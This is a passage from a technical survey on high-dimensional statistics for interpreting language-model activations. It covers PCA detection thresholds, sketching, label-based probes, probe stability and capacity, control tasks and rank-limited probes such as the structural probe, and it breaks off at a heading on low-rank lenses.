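With 16,384 samples, the estimated direction is 19 degrees from the true one. With 1,024 samples it is 61 degrees away, although the top eigenvalue, 9.33, is still above the noise edge. Noise alone rarely produces an eigenvalue above 9.1 at this size, so 9.33 is good evidence that the data contain a signal, even though the top eigenvector is a poor estimate of its direction. At 1,024 samples, PCA cannot recover a feature with ℓ of 2 or less. The estimate is then hardly better than a random direction, whose squared cosine with the true direction would average 1/4,096.

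The last column of the table, 1 + ℓ times the squared cosine, is the variance of new activations along the estimated direction. At 1,024 samples, the variance along that direction is 9.33 in the data used to estimate it but only 1.71 in new data. The true variance along u is 4, so the eigenvalue makes the feature look more than twice as strong as it is, even though the estimated direction captures little of it.

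The share of variance explained is a poor guide to whether a component is a real, recoverable feature. Here the feature's direction holds 4 of the 4,099 units of variance, or about 0.1%, yet 16,384 samples are enough to recover it well.

### Sketching as a loss of samples

The worst-case sketching bounds say little when a signal is only slightly stronger than the noise. Yang and colleagues worked out exactly what happens in that case under the spiked model. They replaced the n rows of the data matrix with r random mixtures of those rows, then ran PCA on the mixtures. If the mixtures are orthogonal (at right angles to one another and of equal length), the threshold becomes √(p/r) and the squared cosine becomes

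(1 − p/(rℓ²)) / (1 + p/(rℓ))

The accuracy after an orthogonal sketch to r rows does not depend on the original number of rows n, so sketching gives the same accuracy as collecting only r samples. Sketching 16,384 activations down to 1,024 rows lowers the squared cosine from 0.90 to 0.24.

Mixing 16,384 activations into 1,024 rows with randomly signed weights cancels the feature's contributions as much as the noise, so there is no benefit from averaging. The noise in each mixture has the same variance as before mixing, while the signal as a whole keeps only r/n of its energy.

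Sketching methods differ in how much signal they keep and in what they require of the data.

| Method | How it makes the r rows | Share of signal energy kept | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orthogonal | Mixes all the rows with orthogonal random weights | r/n | None |
| Randomised Hadamard | Flips signs at random, applies a fast fixed transform and samples the result | r/n | None |
| Row sampling | Keeps about r of the original rows | r/n | Signal spread over many rows |
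| CountSketch, normalised | Puts each row in one of r random groups and adds up each group with random signs | (r/n)(1 − exp(−n/r)) | Signal spread over many rows |
| Gaussian | Mixes all the rows with independent random weights | Less than orthogonal | None |

Row sampling takes the least computation, but it can miss a feature that appears in only a few activations. The Hadamard method avoids this by spreading each row's content across all the rows before sampling, which adds a logarithmic factor to the computing time. CountSketch loses some signal because some of its groups are empty. The loss is negligible with an average of 16 rows per group, but about 14% with two. Gaussian weights stretch some mixtures more than others. For strong signals, this multiplies the error (1 minus the squared cosine) by about 1 + r/n compared with an orthogonal sketch, an increase of 6% at r = n/16 and 50%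 at r = n/2. Yang and colleagues conclude that fast orthogonal sketches such as the Hadamard method are the best choice.

They also found that the accuracy hardly varies from one random sketch to another when the dataset is large. Different sketches then give errors of similar size but in different directions.

Random projection of the activations themselves, which reduces p instead of n, is even more costly for a weak feature. Projecting onto m random orthogonal directions leaves the noise variance at 1 but shrinks ℓ to about ℓm/p, because only m/p of the feature's squared length survives. The ratio γ falls too, to m/n, but not by enough to compensate. The new threshold is

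ℓ > p/√(mn)

*Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* projects onto 64 directions. With p = 4,096 and 16,384 samples, a projection of that size would raise the detection threshold from 0.5 to 4, so PCA would miss the example feature. Detecting it would take about 29,000 samples, compared with 455 in the full space.

### What labels change

PCA uses no labels. Suppose instead that the score is a known label y, equal to +1 for half of the activations and −1 for the rest. The simplest probe direction is the average of y·h over the sample. The signal part of this average is √ℓ·u, and the noise part is a random vector with squared length of about p/n, so

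squared cosine ≈ ℓ/(ℓ + γ)

This formula has no threshold. In the example with ℓ = 3, the squared cosine is 0.92 at 16,384 samples, 0.43 at 1,024, and still 0.25 at 455, where PCA finds nothing. PCA searches every possible direction for the one with the most variance, so a weak feature has to exceed the most extreme of thousands of noise directions. A probe with a single set of labels needs no search because the labels fix the average in advance, so it gets gradually worse as data become scarcer.

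With less data, a probe's accuracy falls more slowly than the quality of its direction. At 1,024 samples, the probe direction is 49 degrees from the true direction u, but it still classifies new activations with 87% accuracy, compared with 96% for u. High held-out accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the direction is right. A least-squares probe also inverts an estimated covariance matrix, so it is unreliable when the number of samples n is close to the dimension p, unless regularisation keeps the inverse stable.

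*Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (2019) calculates the lowest possible error when a fraction of the data from two Gaussian classes has labels. Below the detection threshold, adding unlabelled data barely helps. Above it, learning from unlabelled data alone quickly becomes almost as good as learning from both kinds. Running PCA on a large unlabelled set before training a probe on a small labelled one is therefore reasonable for strong features but not for weak ones.

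### Maps with many outputs

The search returns when a readout has many outputs. Suppose there are q labels, uncorrelated and each with variance 1, and the feature's score is one unknown combination of them. The averages of label times activation now form a p × q matrix with noise of variance 1/n in every entry. Its leading singular direction carries a trace of the feature only if

ℓ > √(pq)/n

With p = 4,096 and n = 16,384, the threshold is 0.026 for 45 labels and 0.25 for 4,096 labels. The formula holds in the limit of large p and q, so with few labels the transition is gradual. With one label the formula doesn't apply, because the matrix has a single column and there is no combination of labels to find. A lens translator is at the other extreme, with as many outputs as inputs.

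*On estimation in the reduced-rank regression* (2014) studies maps of this type, fitted by least squares. It finds that when the dimensions grow with the sample size, the singular values of the fitted map do not converge to those of the true map. Recovering the true values requires a correction function, and a true value produces an outlier among the fitted ones only if it exceeds a threshold. A researcher who plots a fitted translator's singular values to choose a rank is therefore relying on distorted values.

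A lens's outputs are also noisy, because they are activations from a later layer. Mergny and Zdeborová (2025) analyse two data tables that share a feature in *Spectral Thresholds in Correlated Spiked Models*. The feature has strength λ₁ in one table and λ₂ in the other, and its scores in the two tables have correlation ρ. The cross-covariance matrix, which holds the covariance between each column of one table and each column of the other, has its own noise bulk and threshold. Partial least squares (PLS), a standard method for relating two tables, uses this matrix's leading singular directions.

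Their formulas show that using a second table can help or hurt detection. Suppose the number of samples and both dimensions are 4,096, so that PCA on either table has a threshold of 1. If ρ = 1 and both strengths are 0.8, the cross-covariance detects the feature even though PCA misses it in each table. If ρ = 0.1 and both strengths are 1.5, PCA finds the feature in each table but the cross-covariance doesn't. Mergny and Zdeborová found that PLS helps most when a strong signal in one table can help recover a weaker, well-correlated signal in the other. They also showed that PLS performs worse than the best possible method.

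Another option is canonical correlation analysis, which first rescales each table by its inverse covariance. In this model it detects only a subset of the features that the plain cross-covariance detects, even when the number of samples exceeds the combined dimensions of the two tables. Estimating the inverse adds noise that outweighs the benefit of rescaling.

The order of the singular directions can be wrong too. When the correlation is imperfect, one shared feature can produce two outlying singular values, and both of the corresponding directions correlate with that feature. Mergny and Zdeborová simulated two features, the first with a strength of 40 in each table and a correlation of 0.1, and the second with a strength of 10 and a correlation of 0.15. The first feature took ranks 1 and 2, and the second took ranks 3 and 4. A rank-2 truncation would contain the first feature twice and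 leave out the second, even though the second is more strongly correlated.

Léger and Chatelain (2025), in *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares*, found the same duplication and two other distortions. A strong pattern present in only one table can produce an outlying singular value whose paired direction in the other table is only noise. Even a feature that is perfectly correlated across the tables is recovered with a skew, which disappears only when the signal is very strong. They note that their theory doesn't cover a single output.

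### A stability rule for probes

The spiked formulas assume a specific kind of noise. A more general tool is the Davis–Kahan theorem, which bounds how far an error in a matrix can rotate its leading directions. Let Γ be the true matrix, Γ̂ the estimate, Δ the operator norm of their difference, and gap the difference between the k-th and (k+1)-th eigenvalues of Γ. A convenient version of the theorem is

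sin Θ ≤ 2Δ/gap

where Θ is the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces of dimension k. The factor of 2 disappears if the (k+1)-th eigenvalue comes from Γ̂ instead of Γ. A wide gap protects the subspace, while two nearly equal eigenvalues allow a small error to mix their directions freely.

Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, turns this into a rule for probes. A probe that uses the top k eigenvectors of Γ, the average of hhᵀ over activations without subtracting the mean, is stable if Δ is smaller than the gap. Huang also bounds how often the estimated probe disagrees with the best linear probe in the true subspace, and calculates that the number of samples should grow as log d divided by the square of the gap.

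The rule is too lenient by a factor of two to serve as a guarantee. Suppose the true variances along two directions are 2 and 1, and the estimates are 1.49 and 1.51. The gap is 1 and Δ is only 0.51, yet the estimated top direction is 90 degrees from the true one. The sample-size formula also leaves out a factor that depends on the length of the activation vectors. When there is noise in every dimension, as in the spiked model, the squared length is proportional to the dimension p, so the number of samples needed does grow with p.

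In the 4,096-dimensional example, the gap is 3. By random matrix theory, Δ is about 1.3 with 16,384 samples, 3.1 with 4,096 and 8 with 1,024. The rule accepts the estimate from 16,384 samples and rejects the one from 1,024, which is sensible. It also rejects the estimate from 4,096 samples, whose squared cosine is 0.67. Huang acknowledges that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a failed check doesn't mean the direction is wrong.

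Huang tested the rule on synthetic Gaussian and heavy-tailed data with 100 to 1,000 samples. The rotation stayed below Δ/gap, and the disagreement between the estimated and best probes changed sharply around 500 samples. Huang could calculate Δ exactly in these tests because the true distribution was known. A researcher studying a language model has to estimate Δ, and the paper does not test the rule on activations from a real model.

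A larger problem is that Γ contains no labels, so the rule checks only whether the sample determines the top eigenvectors well. Like PCA before a probe, it assumes that these eigenvectors hold the information the probe needs. A large common mean or a few rogue dimensions can create a wide gap, and the probe will then pass the check even if the property of interest lies in other directions.

### How real activations differ from the model

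Real data rarely fit the spiked model, which assumes a few strong directions in noise that is equally strong in every direction. *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (2026) notes that covariance eigenvalues follow a power law in many domains, including network activations, and *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) notes the same tendency in large language datasets. Eigenvalues that follow a power law fall smoothly, so no clear line separates signal from noise.

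Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, studied recovery under such spectra. They applied random projections to activations from ResNet18, an image network, to imitate recording from a limited number of neurons. Random matrix theory accurately predicted the overlap between the original and recovered eigenvectors when they used the full spectrum. The projections preserved only the leading eigenvectors, and preserved fewer of them as the number of neurons fell. Kang and colleagues point out that earlier bounds based on white noise can be too loose to be useful for such data.

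The loss is gradual and begins with neighboring directions mixing together. Suppose the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i^1.2, an exponent Kang and colleagues use in their simulations. The squared error in 4,096 dimensions, by a standard first-order approximation, stays below 10% for roughly the first six directions with 1,024 samples and for the first 26 with 16,384.

This gradual loss can reverse the result of a comparison. In one simulation, Kang and colleagues compared two artificial models with an artificial brain. The first model matched the brain on its three leading directions, and the second matched it on the next three. The second was truly more similar, but with only 30 neurons the first scored higher because the directions it matched were easier to recover. Comparing two layers or two language models through their top components could go wrong in the same way.

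There is also evidence that thresholds exist outside the white-noise model. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) argues that the tail of a power-law spectrum behaves like white noise in high dimensions, so signals that are too weak still merge with the edge of a noise bulk. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) finds a similar transition in simulations of training on power-law inputs. The value √γ doesn't carry over, because it depends on the noise being equal in every direction. For strong signals, Yang and colleagues show that unequal noise makes recovery harder even if its average variance stays at 1. Unequal noise multiplies the γ/ℓ² term in the cosine formula by the mean of the squared eigenvalues of the noise covariance. In one of their examples, where the covariance between dimensions decays by 10% per step, the multiplier is about 9.5.

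*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) applies the white-noise formulas directly to language models, arguing that normalisation and large layer widths make activations close enough to white noise for the Marchenko–Pastur law to serve as a baseline. A small classifier uses spectral measurements from a sliding window of tokens to detect hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This shows that the spectrum is informative, but the classifier learns from labelled examples, so it could work even if the noise model were wrong. The paper also describes a signal as detectable when its true eigenvalue exceeds the noise edge. This is too strict, because the spike in the example with 1,024 samples is detectable even though its true eigenvalue is 4 and the noise edge is 9.

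The formulas also assume independent samples, but tokens from the same text have related activations, so counting tokens can greatly overstate n. In the extreme case where every activation appears 16 times, 16,384 rows contain only as much information as 1,024.

Heavy tails cause a different error. In the 4,096-dimensional example, a typical activation has a squared length of about 4,096. If one of 1,024 activations is three times as long as usual, it alone produces an eigenvalue of at least 36, far above the noise edge of 9. The top principal component then points in nearly the same direction as that activation. Clipping extreme values can help. In Huang's heavy-tailed tests, moderate clipping gave the most accurate subspace, while heavy clipping also weakened the signal.

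A statistically real spike may still have nothing to do with learning. Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, followed spikes through networks with random weights. Spikes from the input weakened with each layer, and some merged into the bulk. Earlier work they cite showed that certain activation functions can create outlying eigenvalues even when the input has no structure. Tanh avoids this because it is symmetric about zero, but GELU, which many language models use, does not meet their condition. An untrained copy of the network is therefore a better baseline than pure noise.

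When there are several features, each has its own threshold. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, added increasing amounts of noise to the training data of linear networks and found that the networks lost the features in a sequence of separate transitions. A low-rank picture of noisy data can therefore recover several features accurately and still miss others that the model uses.

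A small singular value does not always indicate noise. The spiked model describes samples, but researchers also truncate weight matrices, where training can shape the smallest singular values as well as the largest. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the range the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for random matrices. Some matrices had singular values both below and above this range. The corresponding directions lined up closely with individual eigenvectors of the layer's activation covariance matrix, while directions with singular values inside the range mostly did not.

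Staats and colleagues then removed one tenth of the singular values at a time from Pythia's matrices and measured the increase in perplexity. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage, but in the up- and down-projection matrices of the feed-forward layers, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. In a BERT model trained to answer yes-or-no questions, removing the smallest values before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning works largely through these weak directions, which truncation discards first.

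## How do concept probes behave as their rank is reduced?

A yes-or-no linear probe already has rank one, so limiting its rank changes nothing. A probe with K labels uses at most K − 1 directions, because only the differences between its scores affect the softmax probabilities and the winning label. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) proves this bound for probes that identify a position in the input. With 11 possible positions, such a probe uses at most ten directions of an activation that has at least 1,024 dimensions.

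A rank limit matters only for probes that have many outputs or compare pairs of activations through a large matrix. Projecting the activations before fitting, however, can affect any probe, including a yes-or-no one.

Researchers also stack many yes-or-no probes into one matrix and measure its rank. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) does this for probes that detect different kinds of harmful content. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for 95% of the stack's energy. But a second set of probes, trained on activations with the first set's directions removed, also clustered around one direction, at right angles to the first. So the low rank of a stack reflects what its probes have in common, and doesn't show that the model represents the concept in only one direction.

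### The structural probe

The first well-known rank sweep looked for grammar. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether ELMo and BERT represent a sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. Their probe is a k × d matrix B that defines a squared distance between two words:

distance² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B until this quantity is close to the number of links between the two words in a human-annotated tree. For a new sentence, the predicted tree is the one that joins all the words with the smallest total probe distance. The score is the share of the annotated links that this tree contains.

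With no limit on rank, the probe recovered 82.5% of links from BERT-large and 77.0% from ELMo. A baseline that joins each word to the next recovered 48.9%. When Hewitt and Manning varied the probe's maximum rank, k, accuracy stopped improving at about 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 768 or 1,024.

The rank at which the probes plateau may come partly from the geometry of trees. For three words in a chain, the squared distances have to be 1, 1 and 2, which requires a right angle and so two dimensions. Reproducing the distances in a tree of n words exactly takes n − 1 dimensions, or 49 for a 50-word sentence. Hewitt and Manning noticed that all three of their models needed about the same rank and left the reason open. Tree geometry is one possible explanation, and if it's right, the plateau is less informative about the models than it seems.

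### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang varied rank to find out how much of a probe's success comes from memorisation. Their control task, described earlier, gives each distinct word a random tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with at least one nonlinear hidden layer. For parts of speech, they tried linear probes of rank 2, 4, 10 and 45, and MLPs with hidden layers of the same sizes. The table shows percent accuracy on ELMo's first layer.

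| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no added limit | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, reduced hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

(The paper gives the size of the reduced hidden layer as 10 in one place and 45 in another.)

Reducing the linear probe to rank 10 lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points on real tags and 7.2 points on random ones. The limit therefore reduced memorisation more than grammatical tagging, but the probe still got 64% of the random tags right.

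Results were less clear-cut for dependency edges, the task of finding the word that each word depends on. The linear option is a bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words as hᵢᵀAhⱼ, where A is a d × d matrix whose rank can be as high as 1,024. Hewitt and Liang tried limiting the rank to 5, 10, 50 and 100, but for this probe they chose to penalize large weights and leave the rank unlimited. This setting gave 91.0% accuracy and a selectivity of only 7.9.

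Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the word embeddings, so a probe can more easily recognise individual words there and store their tags.

### Simple probes and word identity

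If memorisation were the only danger, the simplest probe would be the best one. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, showed where that leads. They controlled complexity with the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. (For the toy matrix M it is 3 + 1 = 4.) The probe minimises

prediction loss + λ × nuclear norm

and a larger λ pushes more of the singular values to zero. This works as a smooth substitute for a rank limit. For each combination of language, task and word representation, they trained 50 probes this way and 50 with a hard rank limit. They then kept the Pareto frontier, the probes that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity.

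The simplest probes did worse with BERT than with one-hot vectors, which identify the word but contain nothing about its context. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, probes predicted parts of speech more accurately from one-hot vectors and from fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, than from BERT at every level of the nuclear norm. Rank-limited probes showed a similar trend.

Taken literally, this result means that BERT contains less grammar than a word list. Pimentel and colleagues call that conclusion nonsensical and attribute it to the task. Looking up each word in a dictionary of training-set labels already gives the correct part of speech 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the language, and a very simple probe can't use much beyond word identity.

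The setup also favored the one-hot vectors. They were the only vectors that training could adjust, and the nuclear norm was computed on the probe's matrix but not on the table of vectors. Unlike rank, the nuclear norm also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by ten lets a probe make the same predictions with a tenth of the norm.

On full dependency parsing, which requires context, BERT regained its lead over fastText. Pimentel and colleagues summarised each frontier by the area under it, which in English was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. Marathi was an exception, with 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText.

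### The search for the smallest subspace

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, asked how few dimensions contain a property. They trained projections to every number of dimensions from 1 to 32, then to 64, 128 and so on, each together with an MLP that predicts the property from the projected activation. They reported the smallest number of dimensions whose accuracy came within 5 points of the best.

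| Task | Dimensions, real labels | Dimensions, random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 4–10 | 26–256 |
| Type of link between two words | 3–6 | 24–512 |
| Which word each word depends on | 11–21 | 7–23 |

The ranges cover every ELMo and BERT layer tested. Real parts of speech and link types fit into far fewer dimensions than random ones. The third task shows no such gap, perhaps because its control has only three possible behaviors (a word attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last), which makes it easy to memorise.

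These sizes depend heavily on the 5-point tolerance. A linear probe for random tags loses 7.2 points between full rank and rank 10, according to Hewitt and Liang's figures, so with a tolerance of 8 points, random tags would also have counted as ten-dimensional.

The sizes are also counts of directions, not of individual numbers in the activation. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, selected individual numbers and found that about 35 of BERT's 768 were enough, on average across 36 languages, to read attributes such as tense reasonably well. Hernandez and Andreas tried something similar with the full set of 45 tags and had to keep about 512 numbers to avoid a significant loss. Their method removed numbers one at a time without retraining the probe, so a smaller set may be enough. Even so, a property that takes up few directions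 can be spread over many numbers, as we'd expect if the activation has no privileged basis.

### How many random labels can a linear probe fit?

Control tasks measure memorisation by experiment, but for yes-or-no labels there is also an exact formula. Suppose n activations in m dimensions receive labels by coin toss. Cover's theorem, as the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) presents it, gives the probability that some linear probe without an offset fits every label. Written out, it is

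P = (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, m−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no m of them lie in a smaller subspace. P is the same as the probability of getting fewer than m heads in n − 1 coin tosses. It equals 1 when n is at most m, and exactly 1/2 when n = 2m. In high dimensions the change is abrupt, so people call 2m the capacity of the probe.

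A linear probe can fit any labels on 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the labels mean anything. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that labelled activations from language models are often nearly linearly separable, but randomly labelled activations would be too when dimensions outnumber examples.

If the researcher first projects the activations onto 64 directions without looking at the labels, the capacity falls to 128 points. The probability of a perfect fit to random labels is then about 96% for 110 points, 4% for 150 and 10⁻²⁰⁰ for 1,000, so a perfect fit to 1,000 labels would be strong evidence that the labels are related to the activations. An imperfect fit is harder to interpret, because a least-squares probe in 64 dimensions would still get about 60% of 1,000 random labels right on its own training data.

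*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar idea for measurement, without training a probe. It estimates the dimension of the smallest random subspace in which the labels remain linearly separable. For random labels on points in general position, this dimension would be about half the number of points. A much smaller dimension shows that the labels follow the arrangement of the activations.

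Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe that has memorised a word's tag therefore also predicts it correctly in new sentences, which is why the 64% in the table can be held-out accuracy. If every example had its own random label instead, memorising the training set wouldn't help on new examples.

### Subspaces chosen with the labels

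The capacity of 128 applies only if the researcher chooses the subspace without using the labels. For any yes-or-no labeling of the 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, some direction w separates the two classes perfectly. A researcher who uses the labels to choose the subspace therefore needs only one dimension, w.

Having more labels does not prevent a low-rank probe from fitting random labels. Suppose that each of the 1,000 activations has one of 45 random labels, and that each label has its own point on a circle. If the activations are linearly independent, some 2 × 4,096 matrix maps each one exactly to its label's point. A second matrix then scores each label by the dot product of its point with the mapped activation, so the correct label always gets the highest score. Together, the two matrices form a rank-2 probe that makes no errors on the training data.

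A rank limit restricts a trained probe once examples greatly outnumber dimensions, as they did in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, but less than one might expect from the rank alone. ELMo's activations have 1,024 dimensions, so a full linear probe with 45 labels has 46,080 weights. A rank-10 probe still has about 10,600 free parameters, because training chooses its ten directions in the 1,024-dimensional space. If those directions were fixed beforehand without using the labels, training would fit only 450 weights. The freedom to choose directions helps explain how the rank-10 probe could learn so many random tags.

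Hernandez and Andreas also used the labels to choose their subspaces, so their control tasks guard against memorisation rather than the small dimensions. *H-Probes* combines the two approaches by first reducing activations to ten principal components without using labels, then training a projection from those ten dimensions to between two and five. The projection can't recover anything outside the ten components, which limits what the probe can memorise.

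But a preliminary projection can make other results look better than they are. *H-Probes* found that probes trained on five separate subsets of the data arrived at very similar subspaces. If two five-dimensional subspaces are chosen at random within the same ten dimensions, projecting a vector from one onto the other preserves half its squared length on average, so the baseline for agreement here is well above zero.

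### What newer models show

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) repeated the control-task approach on 25 models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They probed for inflection (such as past tense or plural) and for the lexeme, the base word behind forms like "walked" and "walking". Linear probes were again more selective than MLPs. Selectivity was 40 to 60 points for inflection and close to zero for the lexeme.

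Li and Subramani take the near-zero selectivity as a sign of memorisation. But a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, just as it determines the random label in the control task. We should expect low selectivity for any property that word form determines this reliably, whether or not the model represents it.

Their measurements also suggest that explained variance can be a poor guide to how many PCA components a probe should keep. Explaining 90% of the variance takes 2,051 of 4,096 components in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but only one in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, because a few numbers in the activation are very large (about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 or 40 in a Llama model). Keeping 90% of the variance would therefore give the Qwen probe a single direction, even though probes on the full activations read English inflection with roughly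 90% accuracy or better throughout these models.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) produced the same failure under controlled conditions. The experiment hid an eight-dimensional set of concepts among irrelevant variation and transferred probes from one artificial activation space to another. As the number of irrelevant dimensions grew from 0 to 56, accuracy after transfer through principal components fell from 99.6% to 57.3%, while accuracy after transfer through directions learned from labels stayed above 99%. Principal components are chosen without labels, which protects against memorisation but may discard the property being probed. Using labels to choose the directions helps keep the property but weakens that protection.

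PCA worked better in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies how a model uses its written reasoning. Each of the 2,000 examples had 10,752 features, so a linear probe could have fitted any yes-or-no labels. Reducing the features to 128 components lowered the probe's capacity to about 256 examples but kept only 52.7% of the variance. Linear and MLP probes on these components both reached about 80% accuracy on one task. On a three-class task, the MLP was about 7 points more accurate, so some of the information in the 128 dimensions was not linear.

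*H-Probes* tested Qwen chat models and models trained to reason step by step, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on finding paths through small trees. In the reasoning models, the probes did better than a baseline with shuffled tree nodes even when the trained projection had only two dimensions. The chat models showed the same structure less clearly. The paper describes its ten principal components as an interpretable setting, not as the true dimension of the signal. The structure was weaker on ordinary math problems. For the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.49 for depth in the reasoning and 0.29 for distance.

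Structural probes also find syntax in more recent models. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained them on 13 models from four families and measured the probe's distance between the subject and verb of an embedded clause in English questions. This distance was shorter than a baseline when the verb was tensed and longer when it was an infinitive, in every model and in most layers. The training trees give the same distance for every clause type tested, so the difference is good evidence that the probe picks up structure from the activations.

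A probe's average score can hide a lot of variation between grammatical relations. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each relation separately. The usual distance between the related words in a sentence and the variety of words at the head of the relation predicted most of the differences in score. A probe could therefore keep its average accuracy at a lower rank while losing a rare or long-distance relation.

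A ridge penalty on the size of the weights can control a probe's capacity for yes-or-no concepts, where rank cannot. Gao and colleagues tuned this penalty separately for each layer and concept in six models with up to 70 billion parameters. Tuning raised accuracy, averaged over layers, by 3.5 points compared with a fixed penalty. It also made the probe's direction more stable. When they repeatedly dropped 20% of the examples and refitted the probe, the typical cosine between the directions was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without.

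Those cosines are weaker evidence than they seem because any two refits share about 80% of their examples. If the probe direction were the difference between the two class averages, random labels would also give a cosine of about 0.8.

None of these newer studies repeats the 2019 experiment on a recent large model with a control task at each rank. The higher selectivity of linear probes has held up, but the specific ranks, such as 10 for parts of speech or 64 for parse trees, come from experiments on ELMo and BERT and are a poor basis for choosing a rank in a current model.

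### Simple and expressive probes

The main argument for simple probes is that an expressive probe can learn the task by itself. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), for example, 591 of 1,272 MLP probes placed the right answer in the top ten at least 95% of the time on their training data. On test data, 426 of those 591 did so less than 10% of the time, and the other 165 did so at least 50% of the time.

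Hernandez and Andreas found similar results. At every layer, a linear probe for real parts of speech scored within a point of an MLP with the same number of dimensions. On random tags, the MLP scored 2 to 18 points higher. They conclude that some of the encoding is nonlinear, but for parts of speech the MLP's extra power went almost entirely into memorising.

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection to judging probes by accuracy alone. Activations generally contain as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, so a powerful enough probe would measure how predictable the grammar is from the text, not how the model represents it.

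The argument against simple probes is that training doesn't require a model to make every property linearly readable. Suppose a model records whether the subject is singular (−1) or plural (+1), and does the same for the verb. The subject and verb agree when the product of the two numbers is +1. The sum of the numbers is 2 or −2 when they agree and 0 when they don't, so no threshold on the sum separates the cases, and no other weighted sum works either. In an artificial version of this problem, Lee and Kondor found that a linear probe stayed at chance (50.1%), while a quadratic probe, which can multiply inputs, was always right.

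They then tested subject–verb agreement on Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. They trained 30 linear probes, applied each to the subject and the verb, and combined the resulting 60 scores in different ways. The table shows AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
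| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The rank-1 version multiplies two weighted sums of the scores and adds a linear term. It has fewer than 200 coefficients, compared with 1,891 for the full quadratic. The full quadratic fitted its training data almost perfectly but did worse on new data. The quadratic probe with a tight rank limit beat both the simplest probe and the full quadratic. Because Lee and Kondor paired subjects and verbs from different sentences, the result shows that the activations contain the information needed to judge agreement, but not that the model combines it.

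When a low-rank linear probe fails to find a property, that is therefore only weak evidence that the property is absent, because it may still be readable at a higher rank, by a nonlinear probe, or with more data. A positive result from an expressive probe is hard to interpret without a control task, and sometimes even with one. After Hewitt and Liang adjusted both probes for selectivity, their best MLP was 1.8 points more accurate than the bilinear probe at predicting dependency edges, but it was also 6.7 points more accurate on the control task. They attribute the gain to syntax that a bilinear probe can't extract, though extra memorisation could account for some of it.

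A simple probe can still pick up a confound, a different property that happens to coincide with the labels. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a linear probe distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy. It easily passed a permutation test, which compares the real result with results for shuffled labels. But the three kinds of problem came in different formats, and format entirely explained the separation. Neither a lower rank nor a control task with random labels would have revealed this, because the probe was detecting a real, easily readable feature of the text rather than memorising labels.

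## Can a trained lens be made low-rank without changing what it says?

A tuned lens learns from the model's own predictions, so it has no human labels to memorise. The risk in limiting its rank is that it would show different tokens. Two studies from 2026 trained low-rank lenses alongside full ones, and both limited only the rank of the translator's difference from the identity.

### LoRA-Lens

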